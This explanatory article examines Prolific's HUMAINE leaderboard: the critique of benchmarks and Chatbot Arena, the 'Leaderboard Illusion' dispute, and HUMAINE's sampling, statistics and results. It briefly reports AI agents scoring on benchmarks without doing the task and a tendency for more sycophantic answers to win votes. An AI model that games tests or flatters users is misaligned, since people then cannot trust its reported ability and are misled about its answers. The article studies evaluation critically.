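# Nora Petrova and Prolific's human-centred evaluation of AI models

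## The case against technical benchmarks and open voting sites

Nora Petrova is an AI researcher at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. She studies how to measure the quality of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and argues that the usual ways of ranking them miss much of what ordinary users care about. She wrote the paper behind HUMAINE with her colleagues Enzo Blindow and Andrew Gordon, a behavioural scientist. HUMAINE is a leaderboard that ranks language models by the judgments of people sampled to represent the US and UK public.

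Prolific sells access to research participants. Its *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* (2026), a talk the company gave at the machine learning conference ICLR, puts its pool at more than 200,000 verified participants in 45 countries and describes preference studies, adversarial testing and data collection for leading AI labs. So when Petrova and her colleagues argue that developers need judgments from representative samples of real people, they are recommending their employer's product. That is a reason to check which parts of their argument rest on data, but it doesn't make them wrong, and people with no tie to Prolific make parts of the same argument.

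An early, undated interview with Unite.AI covered representative samples and safety standards. In April 2025 Prolific released a forerunner of HUMAINE, in which about 500 people tried six set tasks on six models and rated them. Banks (2025), in *Introducing Prolific's human-centered AI model leaderboard*, already made the main complaints about existing rankings and invited AI developers to get in touch about having their models evaluated. Petrova joined the public argument on 22 July 2025 as a panellist in Prolific's webinar *Why AI leaderboards miss the mark* (2025). Prolific launched the new leaderboard on 16 September with an unsigned post, *HUMAINE* (2025). In December Petrova and Gordon made their case in a Prolific-sponsored episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, *Are AI Benchmarks Telling The Full Story?* (2025), where she also criticised the lack of oversight of AI safety.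 *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), the academic version, appeared at ICLR 2026.

### Benchmarks, arenas and training on preferences

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score models automatically. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects.

A preference arena ranks models by public votes instead of an answer key. The most influential is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Any visitor can type a prompt, read the replies of two anonymous models and vote for one of them or for a tie. Each vote is called a pairwise comparison. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model *i* a positive strength π<sub>i</sub> and puts the probability that *i* beats *j* at π<sub>i</sub> / (π<sub>i</sub>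 + π<sub>j</sub>). A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models that were never compared directly can still be ranked through shared opponents. The method works only if the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance, the kinds of prompt stay roughly the same, and chains of comparisons connect all the models.

Developers also use judgments like these to train their models. They collect many pairwise comparisons, fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well with the reward model. Who does the judging, and how carefully, therefore affects the model itself as well as its ranking.

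### What benchmarks miss

Petrova's main complaint at the webinar was memorisation. *5 ways AI leaderboards should evolve, according to the experts* (Bhatia, 2025) paraphrases her as saying that models can score well by recalling test questions from their training data, which defeats the purpose of testing how they handle something new. Her counterexample was ARC-AGI, a set of small coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. ARC-AGI is itself a benchmark, so her example supports building better benchmarks at least as much as it supports turning to human judges.

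Good evidence supports the charge of memorisation. Banks cites studies in which as much as 45.8% of a test had leaked into training data. The computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, adds that close to half of widely used benchmarks no longer separate the leading models, and that AI agents can sometimes score points without doing the task. Bhatia's evidence is weaker. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately very hard test, rose from single digits to above 50% in about a year, but either leaked questions or much better models would produce such a rise.

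Petrova and colleagues add that developers who aim at a score will improve the score rather than the experience it was meant to measure. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They also object that a standardised test does not measure whether a model keeps track of a conversation, adapts its tone or earns a user's trust. On the podcast, Gordon compared choosing a model by such tests to choosing a Formula 1 car for the morning commute.

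Their most striking evidence is that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in HUMAINE but only 13th on HELM, a well-known collection of benchmarks. This suggests that the two rankings measure different things, but it doesn't show which one a buyer should trust. Someone who wants correct answers to technical questions might reasonably choose HELM. Petrova and colleagues don't propose scrapping benchmarks, which they call "indispensable" for establishing what a model can do at a minimum.

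Koyejo gives the best defence of benchmarks, which is that a test can rank models correctly even when their scores are inaccurate. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, and models' accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points. The old scores had been too high, but the models finished in almost the same order, so the benchmark had still been useful for telling better systems from worse ones. Koyejo cautions that a new set of similar questions is only a mild challenge, and that the order may well change when some developers train for a test more heavily than others. A reliable ranking also doesn't show that a system is ready for use. In interviews that Koyejo cites, practitioners in product and policy work often found benchmarks inadequate for substantive decisions, although they too used them to compare models.

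### Three complaints about arenas

Petrova and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a crucial step forward but argue that it is flawed because its voters are self-selected, they often judge after very little interaction, and a single vote has to represent many different qualities.

The site's voters are self-selected, since nobody recruits them, but the effect on the ranking is less clear. Prolific's launch post says only that open sites "likely" have too many tech-savvy users. In a released sample of 33,000 prompts, dozens mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. This lends the claim some indirect support, but it is evidence about topics, and a different group of voters could in principle produce the same ranking. Other researchers have also found that determined users can work out which model is which and vote strategically, a problem that a recruited panel mostly avoids.

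The complaint about shallow interaction rests on common sense. Nobody can tell from one exchange whether a model will still remember the question ten minutes later, so HUMAINE requires at least three turns. But the HUMAINE paper doesn't report a proper test of the complaint, which would have the same people judge the same two models after one turn and again after six to see how often they change their minds.

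Prolific's own later data only partly support the complaint that a single vote discards information. HUMAINE asks people about four specific qualities as well as an overall winner, and the models' ranking does change from one quality to another. But Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, an unsigned report on data through June 2026, finds that one underlying factor explains 65% of the variance across the five ratings. Most of what a participant records is therefore a general feeling about which model was better, so a single vote loses less information than the complaint implies.

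### "The Leaderboard Illusion" and the operators' reply

The best-documented charges against arenas come from outside Prolific. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on 2 million Chatbot Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They have a stake of their own. Many of them work at Cohere, which builds language models and enters them in the arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of their models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. (Nan was also on the webinar panel with Petrova.)

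Singh and colleagues' central finding is that some developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under code names, look at the scores, and publish only the best. The researchers asked the anonymous models who had made them, and counted 27 private entries from Meta before its Llama 4 release, 10 from Google, and none from academic labs. These counts are approximate because models can misidentify their maker.

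Every arena score is partly luck, so the best of several scores is too high on average. To demonstrate this on the live site, the team entered one model twice under different names. The two identical entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them.

The arena's operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the twins' margins of error overlap, so the gap is statistical noise. They are right, but this misses the point, because a developer who picks the best of many tries is exploiting that noise. The more serious disagreement is over how much a developer can gain this way. Singh and colleagues give two figures for their simulated gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. In *Feedback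 on Figure 7*, the operators objected that the simulation only drew numbers from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen. Singh and colleagues' paper now describes a simulation that uses the Bradley–Terry model, so the 100 is probably left over from an earlier version. The operators estimate a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

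A rough calculation suggests the true gain is nearer to the operators' figure, at least for identical entries. The best of 27 equally good entries should score about two standard errors above its real strength. If the twins' margins of roughly ±20 points are 95% intervals, one standard error is about 10 points, so the undeserved gain is about 20 points. More votes per entry would reduce it. The distortion is modest, but 20 points can move an entry up several places in a crowded part of the table.

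Open voting sites can also rank a different model from the one the public can download, a problem that more votes can't fix. This happened with Llama 4. In an April 2025 statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said that Meta had entered a version customised to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the public version.

Singh and colleagues also found that the arena's data is shared unevenly. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. One cause was that the site showed some models much more often than others. At the extreme, a Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of a day's battles, while the small company Reka never got above 3.3%. LMArena complained that the researchers had left open-weight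 models out of their count, and put the share of all open models at 40.9%. The paper's two figures add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on this share. LMArena agrees that it shows the best models more often, and says it does so to give visitors a better experience.

To test whether training on arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on data that was 0%, 30% and 70% from the arena. They then compared each with a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena. The share of wins rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Scores on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, went from 66.5% to 64.4% and 65.9%, so the models had improved on arena-like prompts but not in general. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human voters, and that the 112% therefore doesn't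 measure performance on the arena itself. That is a fair objection to the figure, but the researchers chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the arena's. The experiment makes it quite believable that a lab with plenty of arena data could raise its rank this way, though it doesn't show that any lab did.

The researchers also counted 205 models, out of 243, that had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list of retired models had 47 names. This applied to 80% of proprietary models and 88 to 89% of open ones. Removing a model can distort a ranking if the public's questions change afterwards, because the model keeps a score from the old mix of questions. In a simulation with four invented models, removing one halfway through changed the order of the whole table. The researchers chose the win rates themselves, so the simulation shows that removals can distort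 a ranking, but not how much they distorted the real one.

The operators have since addressed some of the criticism. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of 30 April 2026, provides for a public list of every retired model and a "preliminary" label on scores from anonymous testing until enough new votes come in after release. The 2025 reply had promised a provisional label only for developers who tested more than ten models in parallel. Developers may still enter multiple variants, see the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model, although Singh and colleagues had asked for a strict cap and permanent publication of every score.

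### Would a recruited panel do better?

Critics of arenas tend to overlook their strengths. Visitors bring their own questions, so there is no fixed test to memorise, and they vote in enormous numbers without pay. HUMAINE keeps the basic design of two anonymous models and a free choice of topic. According to The Decoder, arena operators respond to the charge of gaming by saying it is good if testing helps developers build models that suit millions of people's preferences.

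The trouble with that reply is that people partly prefer flattery, and recruiting a better cross-section of the public doesn't remove that preference. Prolific reports in *The State of HUMAINE* that the more sycophantic of two answers wins somewhat more often with its own panel, even after allowing for the general strength of the models.

Recruited panels are self-selected too, since people choose to sign up for Prolific. In late 2024 the team behind a long-running US survey of attitudes to AI put the same questions to 1,510 people from Prolific's "Representative Sample" option and to 1,099 people from Ipsos and other panels, matched more closely to the census. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports that the Prolific group was more educated, more liberal and far more used to the technology, with 64% having had a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29% of the comparison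 group. Answers differed significantly on 82% of the questions. Demographic differences explained little of the gap, so reweighting the Prolific answers by age or politics would not have closed it. The survey measured attitudes to AI, and judgments about which of two replies is better may depend less on who is asked. Still, Prolific suspects that Chatbot Arena has too many tech-savvy voters, and its own sample had a similar skew.

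## How HUMAINE collects judgments and turns them into a ranking

A HUMAINE participant sees two chat windows, labelled Model A and Model B, and types into a single box that sends each message to both language models at once. The instructions, which Prolific quotes in its launch post, ask for any topic "relevant to your work, studies, hobbies, or daily life". The replies appear side by side as the models produce them. After at least three turns (the median is six), the participant gives five verdicts, each of which can be A, B or a tie. The first four compare the models on separate dimensions: Core Task Performance & Reasoning; Communication Style & Presentation; Interaction Fluidity & Adaptiveness; and Trust, Ethics & Safety. The fifth is for the overall winner.

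The median session takes about 15 minutes. Prolific pays £9 an hour, so a typical participant earns about £2.25. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, screens the messages for one-word replies, pasted repeats, aimless changes of subject and attempts to game the study. Participants whose messages are flagged get advice on how to improve, and they are removed after a third warning. Petrova and colleagues report that this removed less than 1.6% of the sample. The screening can't detect whether a participant read both answers before voting.

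Petrova and colleagues send the same messages to both models because, in separate conversations, a terse answer and a long tutorial would prompt different follow-up questions, and the verdict would partly reflect those questions. Sharing messages makes the conversation slightly unnatural. If only Model A mentions a particular drug or restaurant, a question about it also goes to Model B, where it may make little sense. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for a fair comparison, though it makes "fluidity" harder to judge.

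Participants can also see which model is faster, and some of them care. In a comment that Prolific later published, one participant complained of a model "sending one word at a time". HUMAINE reaches its models through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many providers, so some of the delay may come from the provider rather than the model.

### Where the four dimensions came from

The leaderboard that Prolific released in April 2025 also served as HUMAINE's pilot study. Gordon (2025) reports in *How Prolific is building the world’s most user-centered LLM leaderboard* that 514 people, recruited to match the US population, each worked through six tasks with six different language models. They followed up on a job application, planned meals around a food intolerance, organised a European city break, learned about day trading, looked for a friend's birthday present and chose a gadget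 to buy. After each task they gave 30 ratings. Seven covered broad qualities such as helpfulness and trustworthiness, 21 covered narrower ones, and two covered speed and willingness to use the model again.

Petrova and colleagues then used factor analysis to reduce the 30 ratings to a small number of hidden factors that would explain why ratings rise and fall together. If everyone who finds a model accurate also finds it useful, the two questions are probably measuring the same thing. The team tried three, four and five factors. The three- and five-factor versions gave impossible results, in which the factors explained more than 100% of the variance in a rating, while the four-factor version was more stable.

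They also ran a confirmatory analysis, which tests whether the data fit a structure chosen in advance. Their structure had five qualities: task effectiveness, communication, reasoning and understanding, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. The data didn't fit it because participants weren't telling these qualities apart. The estimated correlation between task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006, and a real correlation can't be higher than 1.

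The final four dimensions are a compromise between what the data supported and what the researchers wanted to ask about, which Petrova and colleagues describe as a balance between "empirical support and conceptual granularity". Their results pointed towards merging more. Task effectiveness, reasoning and adaptiveness together formed one closely related construct, yet the researchers kept adaptiveness in a separate dimension. The questions within each dimension agree closely with one another (Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, ranges from 0.89 to 0.97). That doesn't show that the dimensions differ, because if every answer follows one general impression, almost any grouping of questions will score well on alpha. A confirmatory analysis of the final four on fresh data would have been a better test, but the paper doesn't report one.

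The live data show a similar pattern. A single factor, which Prolific calls a halo effect, accounts for 65% of the variance. That implies a correlation of very roughly 0.6 between any two of the five verdicts.

The remaining third is a mixture of noise and real distinctions. Prolific sorted 48,864 votes with a clear overall winner by how the other four verdicts compared with the overall result. In about 42% of the votes, all four favoured the winner, with at most one tie. In another 41%, some favoured the winner and the rest were ties. In the last 17%, at least one favoured the loser, as when someone prefers a model overall but trusts its rival more.

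These contradictions don't look like careless clicking. The ones about trust cluster in conversations on health, law, relationships and religion, where one would expect trust to conflict with charm. People who contradicted themselves in this way also said they were a little less likely to use the winner again (4.27 on a five-point scale, against 4.52 when all the judgments agreed). So HUMAINE measures more than one thing, but it measures general preference far better than anything else. A gap between 2nd place on one dimension and 12th on another is worth examining, but a gap of two or three places probably isn't.

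### Twenty-two overlapping groups

HUMAINE uses stratified sampling, recruiting set numbers of people from each of 22 groups. The US and UK each have three age groups and four ethnic groups. The US also has three political groups, and the UK has five. Most people belong to three groups. For example, a 60-year-old white Labour voter counts towards the British over-55s, white Britons and Labour supporters.

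Prolific aimed for about 1,000 participants per group, whatever the group's size in the population. A sample that mirrored the UK would contain too few Asian or Green-voting participants for researchers to learn much about either group.

The number of distinct people is not entirely clear. Petrova and colleagues count 23,404 participants and 119,890 verdicts, which at five verdicts per comparison makes 23,978 comparisons, barely more than one per participant. By June 2026 Prolific had about 58,000 comparisons but only 23,707 people. It seems more likely that the earlier figure counts completed sessions, since one person could take part once for each group they belonged to and again in later batches, although nearly all the later votes may instead have come from earlier participants. The published formulas don't account for votes coming from the same person, so they treat five votes from one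 person the same as five votes from five people, and the margins of error are probably somewhat too narrow.

Each group had its own tournament, which used an adaptation of TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, to choose pairings. TrueSkill estimates each model's skill and how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every comparison. HUMAINE's version then picks pairs whose result is hard to predict, because a predictable match, such as the best model against the worst, would add little information. Comparisons are limited: 28 models make 378 possible pairs, so a tournament of about 1,000 comparisons could cover each pair only two or three times.

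Raw win rates from the tournaments are misleading because strong models are mostly compared with other strong models. Petrova and colleagues therefore use the tournaments only to collect data. To produce the ranking, they fit a single statistical model to all the comparisons.

### From verdicts to a score

That statistical model is the Bradley–Terry–Davidson model, an extension of the arena's Bradley–Terry model that also handles ties. It gives each language model *i* a baseline skill θ<sub>i</sub>, estimated separately for each of the five verdicts. When a participant compares *i* with *j*, the advantage of *i* is

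η = (θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>) + α(Δu<sub>i</sub> − Δu<sub>j</sub>)

Here Δu<sub>i</sub> is the sum of three adjustments to the skill of *i*, for the participant's age group, ethnicity and politics. The constant α is 1/√3, which keeps three adjustments together on the same scale as one. The probabilities of the three outcomes are

P(*i* wins) = e<sup>η</sup> / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(*j* wins) = e<sup>−η</sup> / Z

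where Z = e<sup>η</sup> + ν + e<sup>−η</sup>. The parameter ν sets how common ties are, and each of the five verdicts has its own. If ν is zero and the group adjustments are left out, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula with π<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>2θ<sub>i</sub></sup>.

The table shows what happens when one model has an advantage of 0.3 and ties are either rare or common. The numbers are illustrative, but the two tie rates are close to those HUMAINE recorded for the overall winner (10%) and for trust (65%).

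| | Evenly matched models tie 10% of the time (ν ≈ 0.22) | Evenly matched models tie 65% of the time (ν ≈ 3.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model wins | 58% | 23% |
| Tie | 10% | 64% |
| Stronger model loses | 32% | 13% |
| Average points, with half a point for a tie | 0.63 | 0.55 |

In both columns, the stronger model wins about 1.8 times as often as it loses. But 1,000 comparisons produce about 900 clear verdicts in the first column and only 360 in the second, so a ranking on trust is much less certain. The points are also closer together, which makes the same difference in skill look smaller.

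A thousand people voting on 28 models will produce some flukes, so the statistical model uses partial pooling, which shrinks the group adjustments towards zero unless the data support them. All the age adjustments for a given verdict share a scale, τ, which grows and allows large adjustments only if age groups disagree consistently. Before any data are included, τ averages only 1/12, so a sizeable estimated difference between groups means the data outweighed a starting assumption that such differences are small.

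Next comes post-stratification, which reweights the results so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population:

θ<sub>i</sub><sup>pop</sup> = θ<sub>i</sub> + α(weighted age adjustment + weighted ethnicity adjustment + weighted political adjustment)

Weighting groups by their share of the population can have a tiny effect. Suppose a model has an adjustment of +0.2 among people under 35, zero in the middle group and −0.2 among people over 55. According to the census estimates in *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes*, these groups make up about 29%, 33% and 38% of US adults. Weighting by those shares lowers the model's skill by about 0.02, because the groups are similar in size. Weighting matters more for ethnicity, where the groups are very unequal.

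Petrova and colleagues use Bayesian fitting, which produces thousands of plausible sets of skills, called posterior draws, instead of one best guess. For each draw, they calculate each language model's expected points from playing every other model once, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie. The average over all draws is the model's Score, or Winshare. With 28 models, the maximum Score is 27 and the average across models is always 13.5. A model's Score depends on which other models are included, so adding a few weak models would raise the Scores of the rest.

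P(best) is the share of draws in which a model comes first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 95.6%. That figure accounts for the uncertainty from a limited number of votes, but not for the possibility that the voters differ from the public. It also doesn't measure the winning margin.

Any ranking built this way can also hide a divided public. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In one imaginary electorate, 60% of people rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse. In another, tastes are mixed but everybody's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*. Every head-to-head result is the same in both, so Bradley–Terry puts *a* first and *f* last each time, even though *f* is the favourite of 40% of the first electorate. HUMAINE's adjustments would reveal such a split only if it followed age, ethnicity or party. It is some reassurance that when Prolific tried statistical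 models that allow for hidden blocs of voters, they didn't predict people's choices any better.

### Do the three traits simply add up?

In the formula, being over 55 shifts a person's preferences by the same amount whether they vote Labour or Reform UK. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption with tie rates, the share of comparisons in which participants named no winner. For each pair of traits, they calculated the tie rates expected from adding the traits' separate effects and compared them with the actual rates. In the US, combinations of age and politics accounted for only 7% of the variation between groups, compared with about 41% for age with ethnicity and for politics with ethnicity. The UK figures ranged from 29% to 50%.

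These percentages are less alarming than they sound, because they are shares of a small amount of variation. The largest departure from addition in the US was 2 percentage points. Much of this could be chance, since the smallest US groups had about 170 observations, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points at a tie rate near 10%. The largest UK departure was 8.5 points, but some UK groups were tiny (only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK).

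Petrova and colleagues defend the additive model as simpler and easier to interpret. They add that splitting people by all three traits at once would leave 47% of the groups with fewer than 100 observations. They concede that they had enough data to include pairs of traits, and that their model may fit ethnicity poorly. The defence is sensible, but their test uses tie rates, which show how often people can't choose, while the adjustments are about which model they choose. Older Labour voters and older Reform voters could declare ties equally often and still favour different models, so the test should have compared which models each group favoured.

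### How representative is the ranking?

Petrova and colleagues' summary of the paper says the leaderboard "reflects the population rather than the sample". That is too strong.

Petrova and colleagues describe weighting all three traits, including political affiliation, to census data, but neither the US nor the UK census asks about party. Social Explorer's *2020 Census FAQ* confirms this for the US, and Pew Research Center notes that no government benchmark exists for party affiliation. The political figures must come from another source, which the paper doesn't name. Gordon's pilot used US voter files compiled by the data company TargetSmart. For its own politically representative samples, Prolific uses 2023 figures from Statista for the US and 2024 polling from YouGov for the UK. Any of these sources would be defensible, and Pew itself adjusts its polls for party affiliation. But party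 support can change a lot in a year, so the source and date should be public. HUMAINE also has no UK political group for people who support no party, and anyone without a recorded affiliation gets a political adjustment of zero.

A bigger problem is that weighting corrects imbalances only in the traits it uses. The pilot weighted by age, sex, ethnicity, politics, education, and whether people lived in a city, a suburb or the countryside. HUMAINE dropped education, sex and location. Losing education is serious because, in the 2024 comparison of survey panels, only 0.7% of the Prolific sample had not finished high school, against 8.3% of the population in the census estimates.

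Matching people on a few traits also doesn't make them alike in other ways, as the differences in attitudes to AI in that comparison showed. HUMAINE's volunteers do online studies for money, and Prolific fills places mainly on a first-come, first-served basis. Giving more weight to the over-55s who took part doesn't make them more like a 70-year-old who would never sign up.

The ranking also draws on participants from just two countries. Prolific's product page *Beyond Technical Evals* mentions participants from the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and North Africa, but describes the core study as American and British. Petrova and colleagues attribute this to limited budgets and the availability of census data, and acknowledge that people in other cultures may well prefer different models.

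## What HUMAINE found about models and about the people judging them

The leaderboard in the ICLR paper dates from autumn 2025 and covers 28 models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of them, and DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came second. The next three, Magistral Medium from the French company Mistral and Grok 4 and Grok 3 from Elon Musk's xAI, had overlapping margins of error. Petrova and colleagues describe many of the lower-ranked models as statistically indistinguishable.

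First place was fairly stable. In an earlier version of the paper, with 27 models and 21,352 participants, Petrova and colleagues put the probability that Gemini ranked first at 97%. The most famous chatbots ranked lower. On the September 2025 board, OpenAI's best entry, GPT-4.1, came 8th and Anthropic's two Claude 4 models came 11th and 12th, according to Tom's Guide's *27 AI models were ranked by the public and ChatGPT came 8th*. By mid-December, Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro led a board of 29 models, as Sinha (2025) reported in *Prolific in 2025*.

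The latest dated standings, from 10 July 2026, cover 54 models. *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that Google held the top three places, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In June Prolific had listed those three as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still fifth of 51, well after newer models had replaced it.

### Why technically strong models can finish low

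Gemini 2.5 Pro's 13th place on HELM is weak evidence for a general claim about benchmarks because it is one model's result. Petrova and colleagues don't say how many models HELM ranked or how HUMAINE's other 27 models compared. A correlation across every model on both lists would have been much more informative.

The conversations help explain why the two rankings might differ. Petrova and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the transcripts, and it classed 71.5% of them as information seeking and only 2.4% as technical assistance. It labelled 92.6% as having achieved what the person wanted, and when both models can answer the question, people have to choose between them on other grounds.

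OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family is a better example. It was released on 9 July 2026 with strong benchmark results in coding and security, and more than 2,000 participants tried its three versions within a day. Terra, the version for everyday business tasks, ranked 27th, the cheaper Luna 36th, and Sol, built for the hardest reasoning, 38th. Bhatia blames a lack of conversational tuning. OpenAI's reasoning models o3, GPT-5, o1 and o3-mini all rank 40th or lower, while GPT-5.2 Chat is 11th.

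Some of those reasoning models are old, which makes the comparison less clear. But GPT-4.1 came out in the same month as o3, without o3's training in long reasoning, and it ranks level with Terra and 13 places above o3. That supports Bhatia's explanation. However, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 rank 16th and 19th, and Prolific counts both among the models that win most clearly on substance, so technically strong models don't always rank in the bottom half.

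There is good evidence that benchmark scores poorly predict which model people will enjoy using for everyday questions. But HUMAINE doesn't check whether the models' answers are correct, so it doesn't show that the benchmarks are wrong about ability or that participants got more accurate answers from the models they preferred.

### Different qualities, different rankings

In the 2025 data, Grok 3 came 2nd on task performance but 8th on both communication and fluidity. Magistral Medium came 2nd on fluidity, 7th on task performance and 12th on trust.

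The paper contradicts itself about which model led. Gemini 2.5 Pro is first on all five verdicts in the results section, but DeepSeek V3 leads on communication style in the discussion. Other versions of the leaderboard make the claim in the results section look doubtful. Prolific's launch post had Grok 3 slightly ahead on trust, and VentureBeat reported after Gemini 3 Pro's release that DeepSeek V3 still led on communication.

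In another July article, on how leaderboards should evolve, Bhatia gives a more dramatic statistic, writing that the top model has a 98.8% probability of being best on a single score but only 41.9% "across the five evaluation dimensions separately". Bhatia credits these figures to the ICLR paper, which doesn't contain them, and doesn't explain the calculation. If 41.9% is the probability of coming first on all five dimensions, some of the drop is expected because winning five contests is less likely than winning one. A model with an 84% chance of winning each of five independent contests has only a 42% chance of winning them all. The same model could therefore still be the favourite on every dimension.

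By June 2026 the pattern at the top had changed. Prolific found that the leading models never did badly on any of the four specific qualities but didn't come first on any of them either. Claude Fable 5 was the exception, 4th overall and 1st on fluidity. (Prolific calls its task scores "mid-pack", although Bhatia puts it 10th on that dimension.)

Terra had the opposite profile, ranking 14th on task performance and 29th on communication. In 199 conversations comparing it directly with Sol, participants who chose one model over the other gave Terra 74% of the votes on task performance and 61% on communication. The gap suggests that people were distinguishing the two qualities, since a general liking for Terra would have produced similar figures for both.

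### Age, and how much of its effect is noise

Petrova and colleagues also compared each model's rank within a demographic group with its overall rank. The average difference was 2.8 places for age groups, 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Their main example is Magistral Medium, which ranked 1st in the US and 2nd in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but 5th and 10th among the over-55s. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants and came first among them in both countries.

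These shifts should be compared with what chance alone would produce. Petrova and colleagues report between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group. Each comparison involves two of the 28 models, so a model appears in roughly 130 to 190 comparisons per group on average, and its win rate within a group has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

The July 2026 board gives an idea of how many places that represents. GPT-5.2 Chat, in 11th, is estimated to beat Terra, in 27th, 57% of the time, so sixteen places correspond to an advantage of 7 points over an even chance, or less than half a point per place. The 2025 board had about half as many models, so one point per place is a reasonable guess for that board. If so, ranking each group purely on its own votes would move a typical model about three places by luck alone, as much as the reported age effect.

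The published group rankings should be steadier than that, because partial pooling pulls each group towards the overall result. The same method, with similar numbers of people, also gives much smaller shifts for ethnicity and politics, so age probably does matter more than those two traits. But the statistical model pools age groups less tightly when their results differ more, which lets in more noise along with the real differences. Petrova and colleagues give no margin of error for the 2.8. Anyone could estimate one from their public dataset by shuffling the participants' ages at random, refitting the model and seeing how large a shift remains.

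Magistral Medium is also a hand-picked example, and the most striking case out of 28 is usually partly due to luck. Its fall from 1st to 5th in the US was largely among models with overlapping margins of error, though its fall to 10th in the UK is harder to dismiss as chance.

Participants over 55 also declared more ties than those under 35, in 12.5% of overall verdicts against 9.7%. On task performance the figures were 39% and 32%, while on communication all age groups were between 17% and 20%. Petrova and colleagues suggest that younger people have clearer expectations of what a model should be able to do. Older people may instead ask about topics on which the models are more alike. The paper doesn't compare the age groups on the same topics.

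Prolific has drawn stronger conclusions in its articles than these data support. Bhatia writes that models tuned on feedback from tech-savvy users "systematically underperform for older populations", but HUMAINE's data don't include whose feedback was used to train any of the models. Prolific was more careful in its launch post, which said that the demographic differences were too small to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

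### If demographics explain only 1%, why sample by them?

The unsigned June 2026 report from Prolific Labs seems to undercut the paper. It says that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge, and calls demographics a "mostly empty" proxy for the person.

The evidence for this is less direct than the headline suggests. The report ties the 1% to only one specific measurement, which is how much people write in their optional comments. It also finds almost no association between demographics and how people's five verdicts fit together (a Cramér's V of 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1), and almost identical relationships among the verdicts in every group. None of these results is about which model people choose. Prolific's more relevant finding is that information about the participant didn't help predict which answer that person would pick.

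Yet the same report describes a consistent difference between countries. The DeepSeek models and Qwen's flagship, which tend to win on substance, rank three or four places higher in the US than in the UK. The reverse is true of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and OpenAI's chat models, which tend to win on style. Prolific explains the apparent contradiction by saying that slight individual preferences, averaged over thousands of people, can shift a model's rank.

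A small difference in votes can produce a large difference in rank, as a made-up example shows. Suppose Americans choose Model A over an equally strong rival 52% of the time and Britons 48%. Someone who guesses votes from nationality alone will be right 52% of the time, and nationality will explain less than 0.2% of the variation in votes. But if A's win rate is 4 points higher in America than in Britain against every opponent, and models next to each other in the ranking are half a point apart, A will rank about eight places higher in America.

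So the two findings are compatible, and part of the original case for demographic sampling still holds. A panel of only young Americans would have ranked Magistral Medium first instead of Gemini, so anyone who wants to publish a ranking for the whole population has to control who votes.

The same arithmetic makes the differences between groups less important in practice. An average shift of 2.8 places on the 2025 board corresponds to about 3 percentage points in win rate. A company with mostly older customers would gain little by switching to the model that older people rank highest, since nearly as many of them would prefer the one it already had. For most models, the data suggest that age groups put closely matched models in a slightly different order. Petrova and colleagues call these shifts "failures in generalisation", which sounds more serious, as if models serve older people badly.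 Demographic sampling is still a sensible precaution against a lopsided panel, but it is very little help in predicting which model will suit a particular person.

### The 66% ceiling

Prolific also tried to predict individual choices from the conversations. Its researchers measured each answer's length, structure, hedging and flattery, added quality scores from a language model, and trained a program to predict which model the participant had preferred. It was right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy was the same for people whose votes were not in its training data. A version that relied on sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, was right only 59% of the time.

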